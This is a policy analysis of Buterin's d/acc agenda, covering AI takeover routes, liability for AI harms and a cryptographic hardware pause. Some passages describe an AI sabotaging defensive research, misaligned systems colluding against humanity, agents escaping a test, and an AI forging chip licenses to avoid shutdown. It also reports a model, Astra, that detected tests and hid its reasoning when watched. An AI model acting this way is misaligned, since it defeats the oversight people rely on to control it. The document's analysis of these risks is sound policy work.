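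Tom Davidson thought people might catch an AI sabotaging defensive work. Employees could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous to act on. He compared the situation to public pressure on OpenAI, where outsiders could list many reforms the company has not made without agreeing that this proves bad intentions.

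Kokotajlo is probably right about research priorities, on which honest experts also disagree. Finished products are easier to check than research priorities. An engineer can measure how many particles a filter removes without trusting its designer, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. So d/acc needs less trust in AI when it helps build simple defenses than when it advises people on what to believe. Even with simple defenses, someone has to choose the right specification and notice which defense is missing.

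The size of the leading AI's advantage matters too. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose one system starts 10% ahead of another. If both grow at the same constant percentage rate, the leader stays 10% ahead. If instead each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own capability, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. Buterin's hope for a personal AI only slightly weaker than the attacker is reasonable if growth is exponential, but would fail quickly if growth is this much faster.

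More competitors would help only if some of them were on humanity's side. Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant suggested that one of them could do better by making a deal with humans against the rest, though critics doubted that humans could enforce it. Davidson concluded more hopefully from Buterin's argument that, with working defenses, the world could be safe even if only one laboratory has solved alignment, which is a reason not to merge all the laboratories into one.

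Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, made the best case for securing the world as well as the AI. He pointed out that people control fire by changing materials, buildings and institutions rather than by making matches safe, and that this work cost the United States more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. He thought AI required similar work because somebody would always build one without safeguards. Kokotajlo also preferred defenses where they were practical, but he observed that societies control murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. For superintelligence, he thought the most powerful systems had to be aligned. The fire analogy is also limited because fire does not search for weaknesses in defenses, as a misaligned AI could.

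### Manipulation and the danger of having one try

Of the routes to a takeover, persuasion is the one where defense looks weakest. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for years, repeated an earlier objection in response to the 2023 essay. He argued that an AI can learn to manipulate people by trying different approaches and checking whether people now hold the desired opinion or do what benefits the manipulator. The defender has no such easy test, because it must distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest argument. A person could block all outside contact, but would then stop learning from other people.

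Buterin's July reply partly answers this. Each person would have their own AI analyst to help them resist the persuader, and less unified media would make it harder for one persuader to reach everyone. He also argued that if events move very fast, it may be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the main decisions. These measures should help with scams and false factual claims, which an analyst can check. They help less against a persuasive moral argument, because even a loyal analyst may be unable to determine whether the argument is wrong. Protecting officials first also leaves ordinary citizens exposed, which fits poorly with a democratic program.

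Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI keeps up with harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. A company can profit from an engaging chatbot even if nobody pays for an AI that counters the delusions, so the defense may be technically possible and still arrive late.

Another early objection was that civilization may get only one try with superintelligence, whereas people had years to notice and repair problems such as smog. Nielsen's account of the American nuclear program shows how much luck can be involved. In 1946, physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, a large mistake by competent people, but one that civilization could survive, unlike a mistake about igniting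 the atmosphere.

Building defenses in advance is a reasonable response. Ordinary epidemics and human hackers can test many of these defenses before a superintelligence does, so people get some practice even if they get only one attempt at the final problem. If returns to computing power diminish sharply, people might also contain an escaped system by running weaker, trusted AIs on far more hardware. But practice against known threats may not prepare anyone for an unknown one. Nielsen noted that if humans can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, discovering it does not take superhuman intelligence. This applies to Buterin's three routes, and an AI might find a fourth that humans have not foreseen.

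### Losing control without an attack

The list of routes also omits the future Buterin had feared in his discussion of the Culture, in which people hand control to AI without being hacked or deceived. A company might let AI make its decisions because its competitors have done so, and voters might let an AI govern because they find it does so better than their representatives. Each step might be voluntary and even sensible, but people could end up unable to reverse it. Filters and secure software don't prevent this. Information defense helps if people give up control because someone misled them, but not if they do it because they benefit from delegating.

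Wei Dai described a related problem with AI systems that sincerely try to help, where there is no attacker to deter. These systems could give people so much power, or so many new temptations, that human values no longer offered useful guidance. They could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments at a user's request.

Buterin opened the 2025 essay by warning of "irreversible human disempowerment", but he still relied on merging humans with AI to prevent it. As a result, d/acc has a detailed plan for surviving an AI attack but a much more speculative one for keeping humans in charge afterward.

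### The claim about militaries

In the 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that the actors most likely to be responsible for a superintelligence disaster were "realistically militaries". He thought the past half-century of biosecurity had shown that militaries are willing to do frightening things and easily make mistakes. He also wrote that their use of AI was advancing rapidly in Ukraine and Gaza, and he expected governments to exempt them from safety rules.

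Buterin had also worried about military AI in 2023, but for a different reason. He feared an army of robots that would obey any order. Human soldiers and officers can refuse, and he credited such people with preventing nuclear wars and allowing the Berlin Wall to open. With robots, he warned, a dictator could get drunk at 10 p.m., lose his temper on social media and invade a neighbor before midnight. Aligning the robots with their commander would make this problem worse, because the danger comes from their obedience. Nielsen made the same point when he argued that the amount of power an AI confers matters more than whether a person operates it or it runs itself.

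In 2025, Buterin gave little evidence for his claim that militaries were the most likely to cause a catastrophe. Military secrecy and rivalry are good reasons to expect recklessness, but private companies were developing the leading AI models and had competitive reasons to hurry. Nielsen expected both military organizations and companies to build models with few or no safeguards.

A commercial developer could also cause a disaster with no military involved. For example, while a company is testing how well its AI agents can break into computers, the agents could escape the test and attack another firm's systems, even though nobody ordered the attack and the company had no hostile purpose.

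The other firm would need the same cyber defenses against these agents as against an army's hackers, so Buterin's list of routes would still largely apply. His preference for tools over highly autonomous agents would also make sense, because a tool acts only when its user instructs it.

Buterin's claim about militaries could still be right, since they may be more reckless than companies and might never disclose a similar accident. But his reasons show only that militaries are dangerous. To rank them first, he would also have to show that companies are less likely to lose control of a powerful system.

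By July 2025 Buterin had widened the category to "military-adjacent actors", which could include a company working closely with an army. He thought political pressure would probably push a dominant AI developer into military work, which would make many alignment methods less likely to succeed. According to EconoTimes, he warned in late 2026 that a closed race, even among safety-minded laboratories, could centralize decisions about advanced AI. This broader concern is easier to defend than the original claim, because a military that adopts a commercial model also takes on any misalignment its developer failed to find.

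## Liability for AI harms as the first regulatory proposal

Buterin began the 2025 essay's discussion of regulation with California's SB 1047, a bill that had already failed and that he considered the main AI regulation proposed in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety measures, including testing before release, and held them liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called it a threat to open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Buterin disagreed because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further from an existing model). He thought that even Llama 3, Meta's open model, probably fell below the threshold.

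Buterin himself criticized the bill as "overfitted to the present-day situation". In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. The bill treated a high training cost as a sign of danger, and Buterin saw two reasons to think this was already failing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released V3, a state-of-the-art model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train. Costs were also shifting from training to use, because newer models such as OpenAI's o1 do more computing for each answer.

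### What the $6 million left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. Because the figure is a rental estimate, it also doesn't show what buying the cluster of 2,048 chips would have cost.

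*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, makes a similar calculation and gives a cost of $2.75 million at the same $2 an hour, but explains that this mostly reflects applying a recipe the developers had already found. They had to run several experiments to find good settings for the later stages of training, and they preferred to report elapsed time because a single dollar figure can mislead. So a newcomer with $6 million could not have built V3 from nothing.

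For SB 1047, however, the narrow figure is close to the right one. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counted only the computing power used in training, at market prices, and excluded salaries and earlier research. A newly trained model came under the bill only if this cost exceeded $100 million and training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Buterin did not mention the second condition. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3 took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3% of the bill's threshold. V3's reported cost was less than 6% of the $100 million threshold. A training run ten times as large would still have fallen below both.

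The bill addressed part of the problem by requiring a state agency to revise the operations threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, which would have changed only with inflation, so it could never have brought a $6 million model under the law. Buterin was right about this, and the bill's text is stronger evidence for his point than the DeepSeek figure alone.

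Buterin's argument is a stronger objection to the bill's test for which models to regulate than to the duties it imposed. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", which it defined by their results, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A legislature could keep that duty and replace the test, but Buterin looked for a rule that would need no such test.

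### Users, deployers and developers

Buterin's first choice was legal liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. A court can consider who caused the damage regardless of what the model cost or how its makers trained it. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often support liability for this reason. He then considered who should pay.

Buterin thought that making users liable would create the best incentives, because the user decides exactly how to use an AI, while its developer often cannot foresee this. Users who have to pay for harm their AI causes will want one that keeps checking what they intend. He therefore expected user liability to encourage "mecha suits for the human mind" over AI that acts on its own, a preference he had held since 2023. He also worried that companies, if liable themselves, might keep their models closed, demand identity documents,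 monitor their customers or refuse to serve whole regions of the world.

Buterin also considered it reasonable to hold deployers liable, meaning the companies that offer an AI model as a service. A person who runs an open-source model at home has no deployer, but Buterin thought this gap was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. He made the same argument about developers, who cannot supervise an open model once they have published it. He added that people often have to fine-tune an open model before it will do something its developer disallowed, which is at least a small obstacle.

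Buterin summarized his position as a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes". A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for dangerous uses and stop them, so the law can require it to. A volunteer who publishes a model can't do this and would have less of an obligation.

This protects open-source developers, but it also rewards giving up control. A company with a dangerous model could reduce its legal exposure by publishing the model, which nobody could then recall. Read literally, the same principle would also reduce the liability of someone who made an autonomous system that nobody controls, which is what Buterin feared most. A sensible version would make developers liable for harms they could foresee at release, but Buterin did not propose one.

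Economists who study accident law usually ask which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees a growing consensus, with many caveats, that AI developers are better placed than users or operators to reduce losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several parties can each reduce the danger, any party exempt from liability will invest too little in doing so. This reasoning supports Buterin's willingness to spread liability along the whole chain more than his preference for placing it on users.

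### When the liable person cannot pay

Buterin acknowledged the classic objection to making only users liable, that they may be anonymous or have little money. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof, because winning a case against them yields almost nothing. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's explanation that this also weakens deterrence, because people ignore any liability larger than what they own.

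Suppose one use of an AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $200,000 precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is worth five times its cost. But a user worth $50,000 can lose no more than $50,000, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing that is an expected loss of $50. The user therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $50 on prevention, even if the law makes them liable for the full $1 billion.

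| Liable party | Assets | Expected loss without the precaution | Is the precaution worth $200,000 to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | $50,000 | $50 | No |
| Start-up | $100 million | $100,000 | No |
| Large business customer | $500 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Major AI developer | $20 billion | $1 million | Yes |

The precaution becomes worthwhile for the liable party at $200 million of assets. Moving liability from the user to the major developer therefore makes the precaution worthwhile, but moving it to the start-up does not.

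Buterin replied that critics can overstate this objection, because the average customer of an AI company is not too small to sue. In the example, the large business customer would pay up to $500,000 for a version with the precaution built in, so a developer could profit by offering one. This works if customers can tell which product is safer and the developer sells the safer version to everyone. But according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software companies currently sell their products as is and disclaim all liability in contracts that consumers cannot negotiate. SB 1047 would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

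Buterin still accepted that somebody with enough money needs a reason to take care, so he added liability for deployers and developers. But some disasters would cause more harm than even they could pay for, and nobody could sue after one that killed everyone. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and would cause $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to pay $1 billion for a precaution worth ten times that much to everyone else.

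In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for catastrophic risks before any disaster happens. If an AI caused a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum reflecting the larger danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that no court has used punitive damages this way, that doing so may violate constitutional due process, and that developers would get only a vague signal about what to fix. It proposes instead that the government insure such disasters and charge developers premiums based on the danger they create. A payout would be meaningless after human extinction, but the premiums would still work as a tax on dangerous development.

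Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, examined which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Using figures from 2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which might raise the money if its investors did not panic. AI companies' finances have changed quickly since then, so his judgments about individual start-ups may be out of date.

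Buterin also concluded that ability to pay may not be the main problem. He guessed that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. Both are in a race they believe will shape humanity's future. Liability changes behavior by making carelessness expensive, so it has less effect on people who think losing the race would be worse than going bankrupt.

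### Owners of hijacked equipment

Buterin's most original suggestion was to hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, if an AI broke into a factory's computers and used them to attack a city's water supply, the factory's owner would have to pay for some of the damage. This liability would give owners of computers and biology laboratories a reason to secure them.

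Holding owners liable when an AI takes over their equipment fits d/acc better than Buterin's other targets for liability because it rewards defense directly. It also works when victims cannot sue the attacker. Buterin conceded that liability does not solve the problem of militaries and other actors "above the law", but a factory owner would be liable regardless of who sent the AI. He briefly compared the general approach to Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising, which he saw as a way to encourage information defense.

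Data breaches are a partial test, since companies have long paid when criminals broke into their computers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace this to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose breaches of personal information. Customers then learned about the thefts and sued. By 2015, according to a study they cite, the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

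The companies responded by buying insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would demand better security, as fire insurers encourage sprinklers, but Schwarcz and Wolff found that this mostly failed. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which could not show whether a company had set up its protections properly. Most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. Attackers also changed their methods, so insurers could not reliably predict future claims from old ones, and they did not expect the surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020.

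The start-up in the earlier example shows why insurance pricing matters. If the law required it to carry $1 billion of insurance, an insurer that could verify the $200,000 precaution could cut the premium by about $1 million, and the start-up would take the precaution. If the insurer instead charged every company in the industry the same price, the start-up would have even less reason to be careful than before, because the insurer would cover the $100,000 expected loss that the start-up used to bear.

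Cyber insurance has had some successes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Someone else in Trout's industry, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, points to several start-ups competing to help insurers price AI risk, including the writer's own employer. These companies might do better than cyber insurers did, but they have few past AI accidents to learn from.

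Insurance would probably not cover the disasters Buterin had in mind. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. An owner whose hijacked equipment caused such a disaster would have to pay alone. That would give a large cloud company a strong incentive to secure its equipment, but a hospital could go bankrupt because of somebody else's attack. Buterin didn't specify whether owners should pay only if they had neglected basic security, which would be fairer.

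Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends nearly the opposite, based on the law for nuclear power. Only the AI developer would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a fixed limit, and it would have to carry insurance. Insurers could then work out how much they might owe, which would make them more willing to offer cover. But the factory owner would lose the incentive to secure its equipment that Buterin wanted to create. A legislature would have to choose between making catastrophe insurance easier to buy and giving everyone that incentive.

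### Proof, delay and the burden on small developers

Even when the responsible party is rich, American law generally requires a victim to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, prefers strict liability for advanced AI, under which the defendant pays even after taking precautions. The same rule applies to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Buterin did not choose between these rules, although they create very different burdens for developers.

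Under either rule, the victim must still show that the AI caused the harm. A developer might argue that a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would accept this defense only for sophisticated tricks, since a developer could otherwise build weak safeguards and blame the people who got past them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers already have to design against misuse they can reasonably foresee. It would also treat a developer as knowing about any danger identified in its own logs or risk assessments.

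That last rule is fair to victims but could discourage companies from looking for dangers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence against themselves, and finds signs of this in cyber insurance. Mandatory disclosure would help. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and to take reasonable care that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it. So liability works better alongside some of the advance rules that Buterin hoped it could replace.

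Scholars disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits should do more than fill gaps until regulators act, because liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. Schwarcz and Wolff think only rules imposed in advance are likely to change much about how companies test and protect their systems. Short AI timelines favor Schwarcz and Wolff's view, because courts may not have time to work out what reasonable care means if superintelligence is five years away. Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the vast majority of injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they create almost no precedents.

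Liability can also be hard on small developers. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine manufacturers, day-care providers and even towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Geistfeld warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth, partly because many victims already have health insurance. Buterin warned against putting liability everywhere, since people need the freedom to innovate "without fear of lawsuits". But the SB 1047 thresholds he criticized as fragile also kept small developers outside the bill. A general liability rule has no such cutoff unless lawmakers add one, which would require them to decide again which models are dangerous.

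### The law by the end of 2026

SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm and limits financial penalties to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the developer of a $100 million model could have faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation that caused harm and up to $30 million for any later one, in addition to damages.

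Other American proposals have favored disclosure over liability. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required safety plans and incident reports, with the heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a planned revision would leave stricter state laws in place.

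The Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act both keep SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drop its $100 million training-cost test. V3 fell below the compute threshold by an even wider margin than the cost threshold, so Buterin's overfitting argument still applies. Utah's revenue test holds up somewhat better because cheaper training doesn't change how much a company earns, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

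One federal draft comes closer to what Buterin wanted. In September 2026, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care can be a basis for lawsuits, but the power to block models goes well beyond liability. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thought divided government made the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. There was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

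The European Union has also moved away from liability rules written specifically for AI. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. The EU's more general Product Liability Directive, in a revised version adopted in 2024, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, and gave member states until December 2026 to put it into national law. It has no training-cost threshold and applies regardless of how a developer built the product, as Buterin wanted. However, it compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and was not designed for catastrophes that leave a developer bankrupt.

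## A conditional pause on industrial AI hardware

In *d/acc*, Buterin wrote that he would choose a hardware pause only "if I was convinced that we need something more 'muscular'" than liability. He did not say that he was convinced or what evidence would convince him. The goal of this "soft pause" was to be able to cut the world's available compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, by about 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment.

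Governments would therefore have to decide whether to build the switch into AI chips and, probably years later, whether to use it. Buterin's condition applies to building the switch, and using it would require a separate warning.

### How the switch would work

Buterin mentioned some simple measures, such as registering AI hardware and verifying its location. These would tell a government where the chips are, but someone would still have to order the owners to turn them off. His more advanced version enforces the shutdown with cryptography:

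1. Manufacturers add a trusted module to every industrial-scale AI chip, built so that the chip's owner cannot alter it. Consumer hardware does not get one.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. At least one of these bodies has no military affiliation.
3. The module checks for all three signatures. If they are there, the chip runs for another week. If even one is missing, it stops.
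4. The signatures are "device-independent", meaning that the same three work for every chip in the world. Either all the machines run or none do.

The last step is meant to prevent the military exemptions that Buterin expected. A law ordering data centers to shut down can include exceptions, but once the three bodies issue a shared signature for one army, every company can copy it. Buterin added that the module could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, which would make it hard to sign secretly for a favored user. A government could still order a batch of chips without the module, so he proposed random inspections to catch this.

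Researchers have since described a closely related design called offline licensing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a license is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents such licenses as a "pause button" and would let a central authority approve or refuse each renewal. That authority could favor one company over another, which Buterin's shared signature prevents.

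Sharing the signature creates a technical problem that Buterin did not discuss. The module has to detect when a week has passed. If it relies on a clock, the owner will try to stop the clock. If it counts the chip's own operations, an owner could leave some chips idle for a year, save the 52 sets of signatures, and use them to keep those chips running during a pause. The usual solution is for each chip to send out a random number that the signers must include in their reply. But then every chip needs its own signature, and the signers can again approve some users and refuse others.

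### Buterin's reasons

Buterin's first reason was that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it. He also thought it would survive changes in technology better than the training-cost test in SB 1047. AI quality had depended heavily on compute for several generations, especially early in each new approach. He concluded that cutting compute 10- to 100-fold could easily decide whether humans beat a runaway superintelligence in a fast-moving fight.

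Buterin thought a pause of a year or two would be valuable because people work differently in an emergency. He wrote that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The number is rhetorical, but Covid vaccines are a fair example of the effect. The benefit depends on people treating the pause as an emergency rather than as proof that the danger has passed.

Buterin wanted to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops". He expected the weekly check to help because going online for a signature is annoying, so people would resist extending the scheme to their own machines. This is probably too optimistic, since people already put up with phones, games and office software that contact a server far more often than once a week.

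His final reason was fairness between countries. Governments already regulate AI hardware through export controls, which he summarized as "we trust our side, but not the other side". These controls also do nothing to slow chips at home when a danger appears. As *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) explains, they put a fixed limit on the chips a company may sell to certain regions.

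Buterin contrasted his proposal with that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. As Buterin described it, Aschenbrenner's plan was for the United States to race to a decisive advantage in AI and then essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting how many machines it could run. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralized power. He preferred to limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate.

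Buterin did not explain why China would sign. Aschenbrenner did, arguing that China would have no choice. But the United States could force China to sign only after winning the race, and a laboratory might lose control of its AI before then. China would also have a strong reason to speed up as soon as it learned of the plan.

### How much progress a cut would undo

Buterin gave no growth rates, so the figures here are illustrations. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold every year, it grows tenfold in about 1.4 years. A 90% cut, which leaves a tenth of the compute, would therefore return developers to where they were 1.4 years earlier. A 99% cut would take them back 2.9 years. The number of years is the logarithm of the factor by which compute is cut, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

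| Assumed yearly growth in compute | Years to grow 10-fold (undone by a 90% cut) | Years to grow 100-fold (undone by a 99% cut) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |

These sums assume that the largest training run shrinks in proportion to the world's total compute, but it might not. Suppose the largest run uses 2% of the world's compute. After a 90% cut, the remaining 10% is enough for five such runs, so a government or company that gathered enough of the working chips in one place could continue at full scale. A 99% cut would prevent a run of that size, because all the working chips in the world would supply only half the compute it needs.

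The exemption for consumer hardware also limits how much compute a pause can remove. If home computers and phones held 3% of the world's compute, a pause that spared them could cut the total by at most 97%. This limit may not matter much for training, because millions of separate home machines are hard to use as one computer, but it matters more for an AI that can run many small copies of itself.

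### Whether the switch could be ready in five years

Chips already in data centers have no such module. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a detailed design for one, but warns that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. Buterin's scenario allowed perhaps five years before superintelligence.

Suppose the world's installed AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and, from some date, every new industrial chip has the module. After about 2.5 years, the old chips provide a tenth of the total, so turning off all the new ones would cut compute by 90%. A 99% cut becomes possible after about five years. If owners also retire a fifth of their old chips each year, these times fall to about two and four years. Faster growth in installed compute would shorten them too, as the table shows.

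The wait starts when factories begin fitting the module to every new chip, not when governments sign an agreement. If factories had started on the day Buterin published his essay, the 90% switch would have been ready in mid-2027 and the 99% switch in January 2030, when his five-year timeline to superintelligence ends. But engineers have to design the module and countries have to negotiate, and allowing just two years for both moves the dates to mid-2029 and early 2032. On that timeline, the 90% switch would arrive about half a year before superintelligence and the 99% switch two years after it.

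By 2026 even that schedule had slipped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of which controls are feasible, describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical". If a two-year effort began in January 2027, a 90% cut would become possible in mid-2031, a few months after the critics expected superintelligence.

Buterin's condition has a serious problem, because convincing evidence that liability is too weak may arrive too late to build the switch. Someone who sees even a modest chance of a five-year timeline should want work on the module to start before that evidence arrives. Buterin's argument that an unused switch does little harm also supports starting early.

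Existing chips might be easier to control than the sums suggest. Rodriguez and Cox summarize an interview in which Kokotajlo asked engineers to develop "retrofit kits" that would limit existing chips to running finished models. Governments could also cut the electricity to data centers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator can disconnect a data center from its main and backup supplies, and outsiders can probably confirm this from its power use or with thermal imaging. This requires no new chips, but a government would have to give the order and could exempt its army. If AI timelines are short, a pause would probably have to work this way, without the main advantage of Buterin's design.

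### What would trigger a pause

Buterin wanted a pause if there were warning signs that near-superintelligent AI was starting to act in ways that risked catastrophic damage, but he did not define those signs. Many supporters of a conditional pause would tie it to tests, requiring developers to stop when, for example, an AI can copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help.

An unconditional pause is easier to explain, and because it begins immediately, there is no risk of triggering it too late. A conditional pause lets safety researchers study more powerful systems before development stops, and it should win wider support because nobody gives up anything until there is evidence of danger. These are good reasons to prefer a conditional pause if the tests for danger work.

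It has become harder to assume that safety tests will show when a pause is needed. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes safety tests in which Astra, an OpenAI model, recognized about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A system dangerous enough to justify a pause might behave well in the test meant to trigger one.

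Buterin may since have become more specific. The Israeli news site Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* attributes to him a proposal for governments to agree in advance on "slowdown triggers", such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment from automation, or signs of losing control of the technology. Development would continue as usual until one of them happened. If the report is accurate, the proposal is an improvement, since an AI cannot conceal mass unemployment by behaving well in a test. But a pandemic may have nothing to do with AI, and a pause would turn off computers that could help design the vaccine. People would also still have to judge whether they were losing control of the technology, and they are most likely to disagree about that.

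### The three signers

A chip needs all three signatures to run, so any one body can stop every chip by refusing to sign. All three must then agree to restart them. Buterin wanted a pause to last one to two years, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that limit.

Requiring all three signatures every week could also cause accidental shutdowns. Suppose each body has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to sign in any given week because of a cyberattack, a strike or a legal dispute. With 156 signatures needed each year, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown is about 14% a year. If any two signatures were enough, it would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but two bodies would then have to refuse to sign to start a deliberate pause. A grace period of several weeks would also prevent many accidents, but it would let a dangerous AI run for longer. Even without a grace period, an AI that attacks the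 day after the bodies sign would have most of a week before its chips stop.

Buterin did not name the bodies that would sign each week to keep industrial AI running. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's 2025 response to Buterin, Noah Weinberger, a politics student, argued that the United Nations Security Council makes a strong AI treaty very unlikely because any of its five permanent members can veto one. If the Council were one of Buterin's signers and had to vote every week to sign, any of the five could shut down the world's industrial AI with a veto. If the Council instead signed automatically unless it voted to stop, any of the five could veto the decision to stop.

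An independent scientific body would avoid the veto, but few voters would have any influence over it. Like the OpenAI board members Buterin criticized in 2023, its officials would probably have to rely on secret information, because companies and armies rarely publish evidence of dangerous capabilities.

### Tampering

Some owners would try to disable the module. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches* makes this difficult by spreading thousands of security blocks across the chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs to work, so an owner would have to defeat a great many of them. This design would require the leading chip designers to cooperate. Each chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data with each request for permission, which may worry operators who keep their data centers disconnected from outside networks for security. Buterin's shared signature would avoid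 this because chips would only need to receive data.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also warns that people might forge licenses to extend their use of a chip. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to do the same. Forgery would be very hard in Buterin's design, because it would require three secret keys held by three separate bodies. But a successful forger could unlock every chip in the world, whereas a license made for one chip unlocks only that chip.

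### States that refuse

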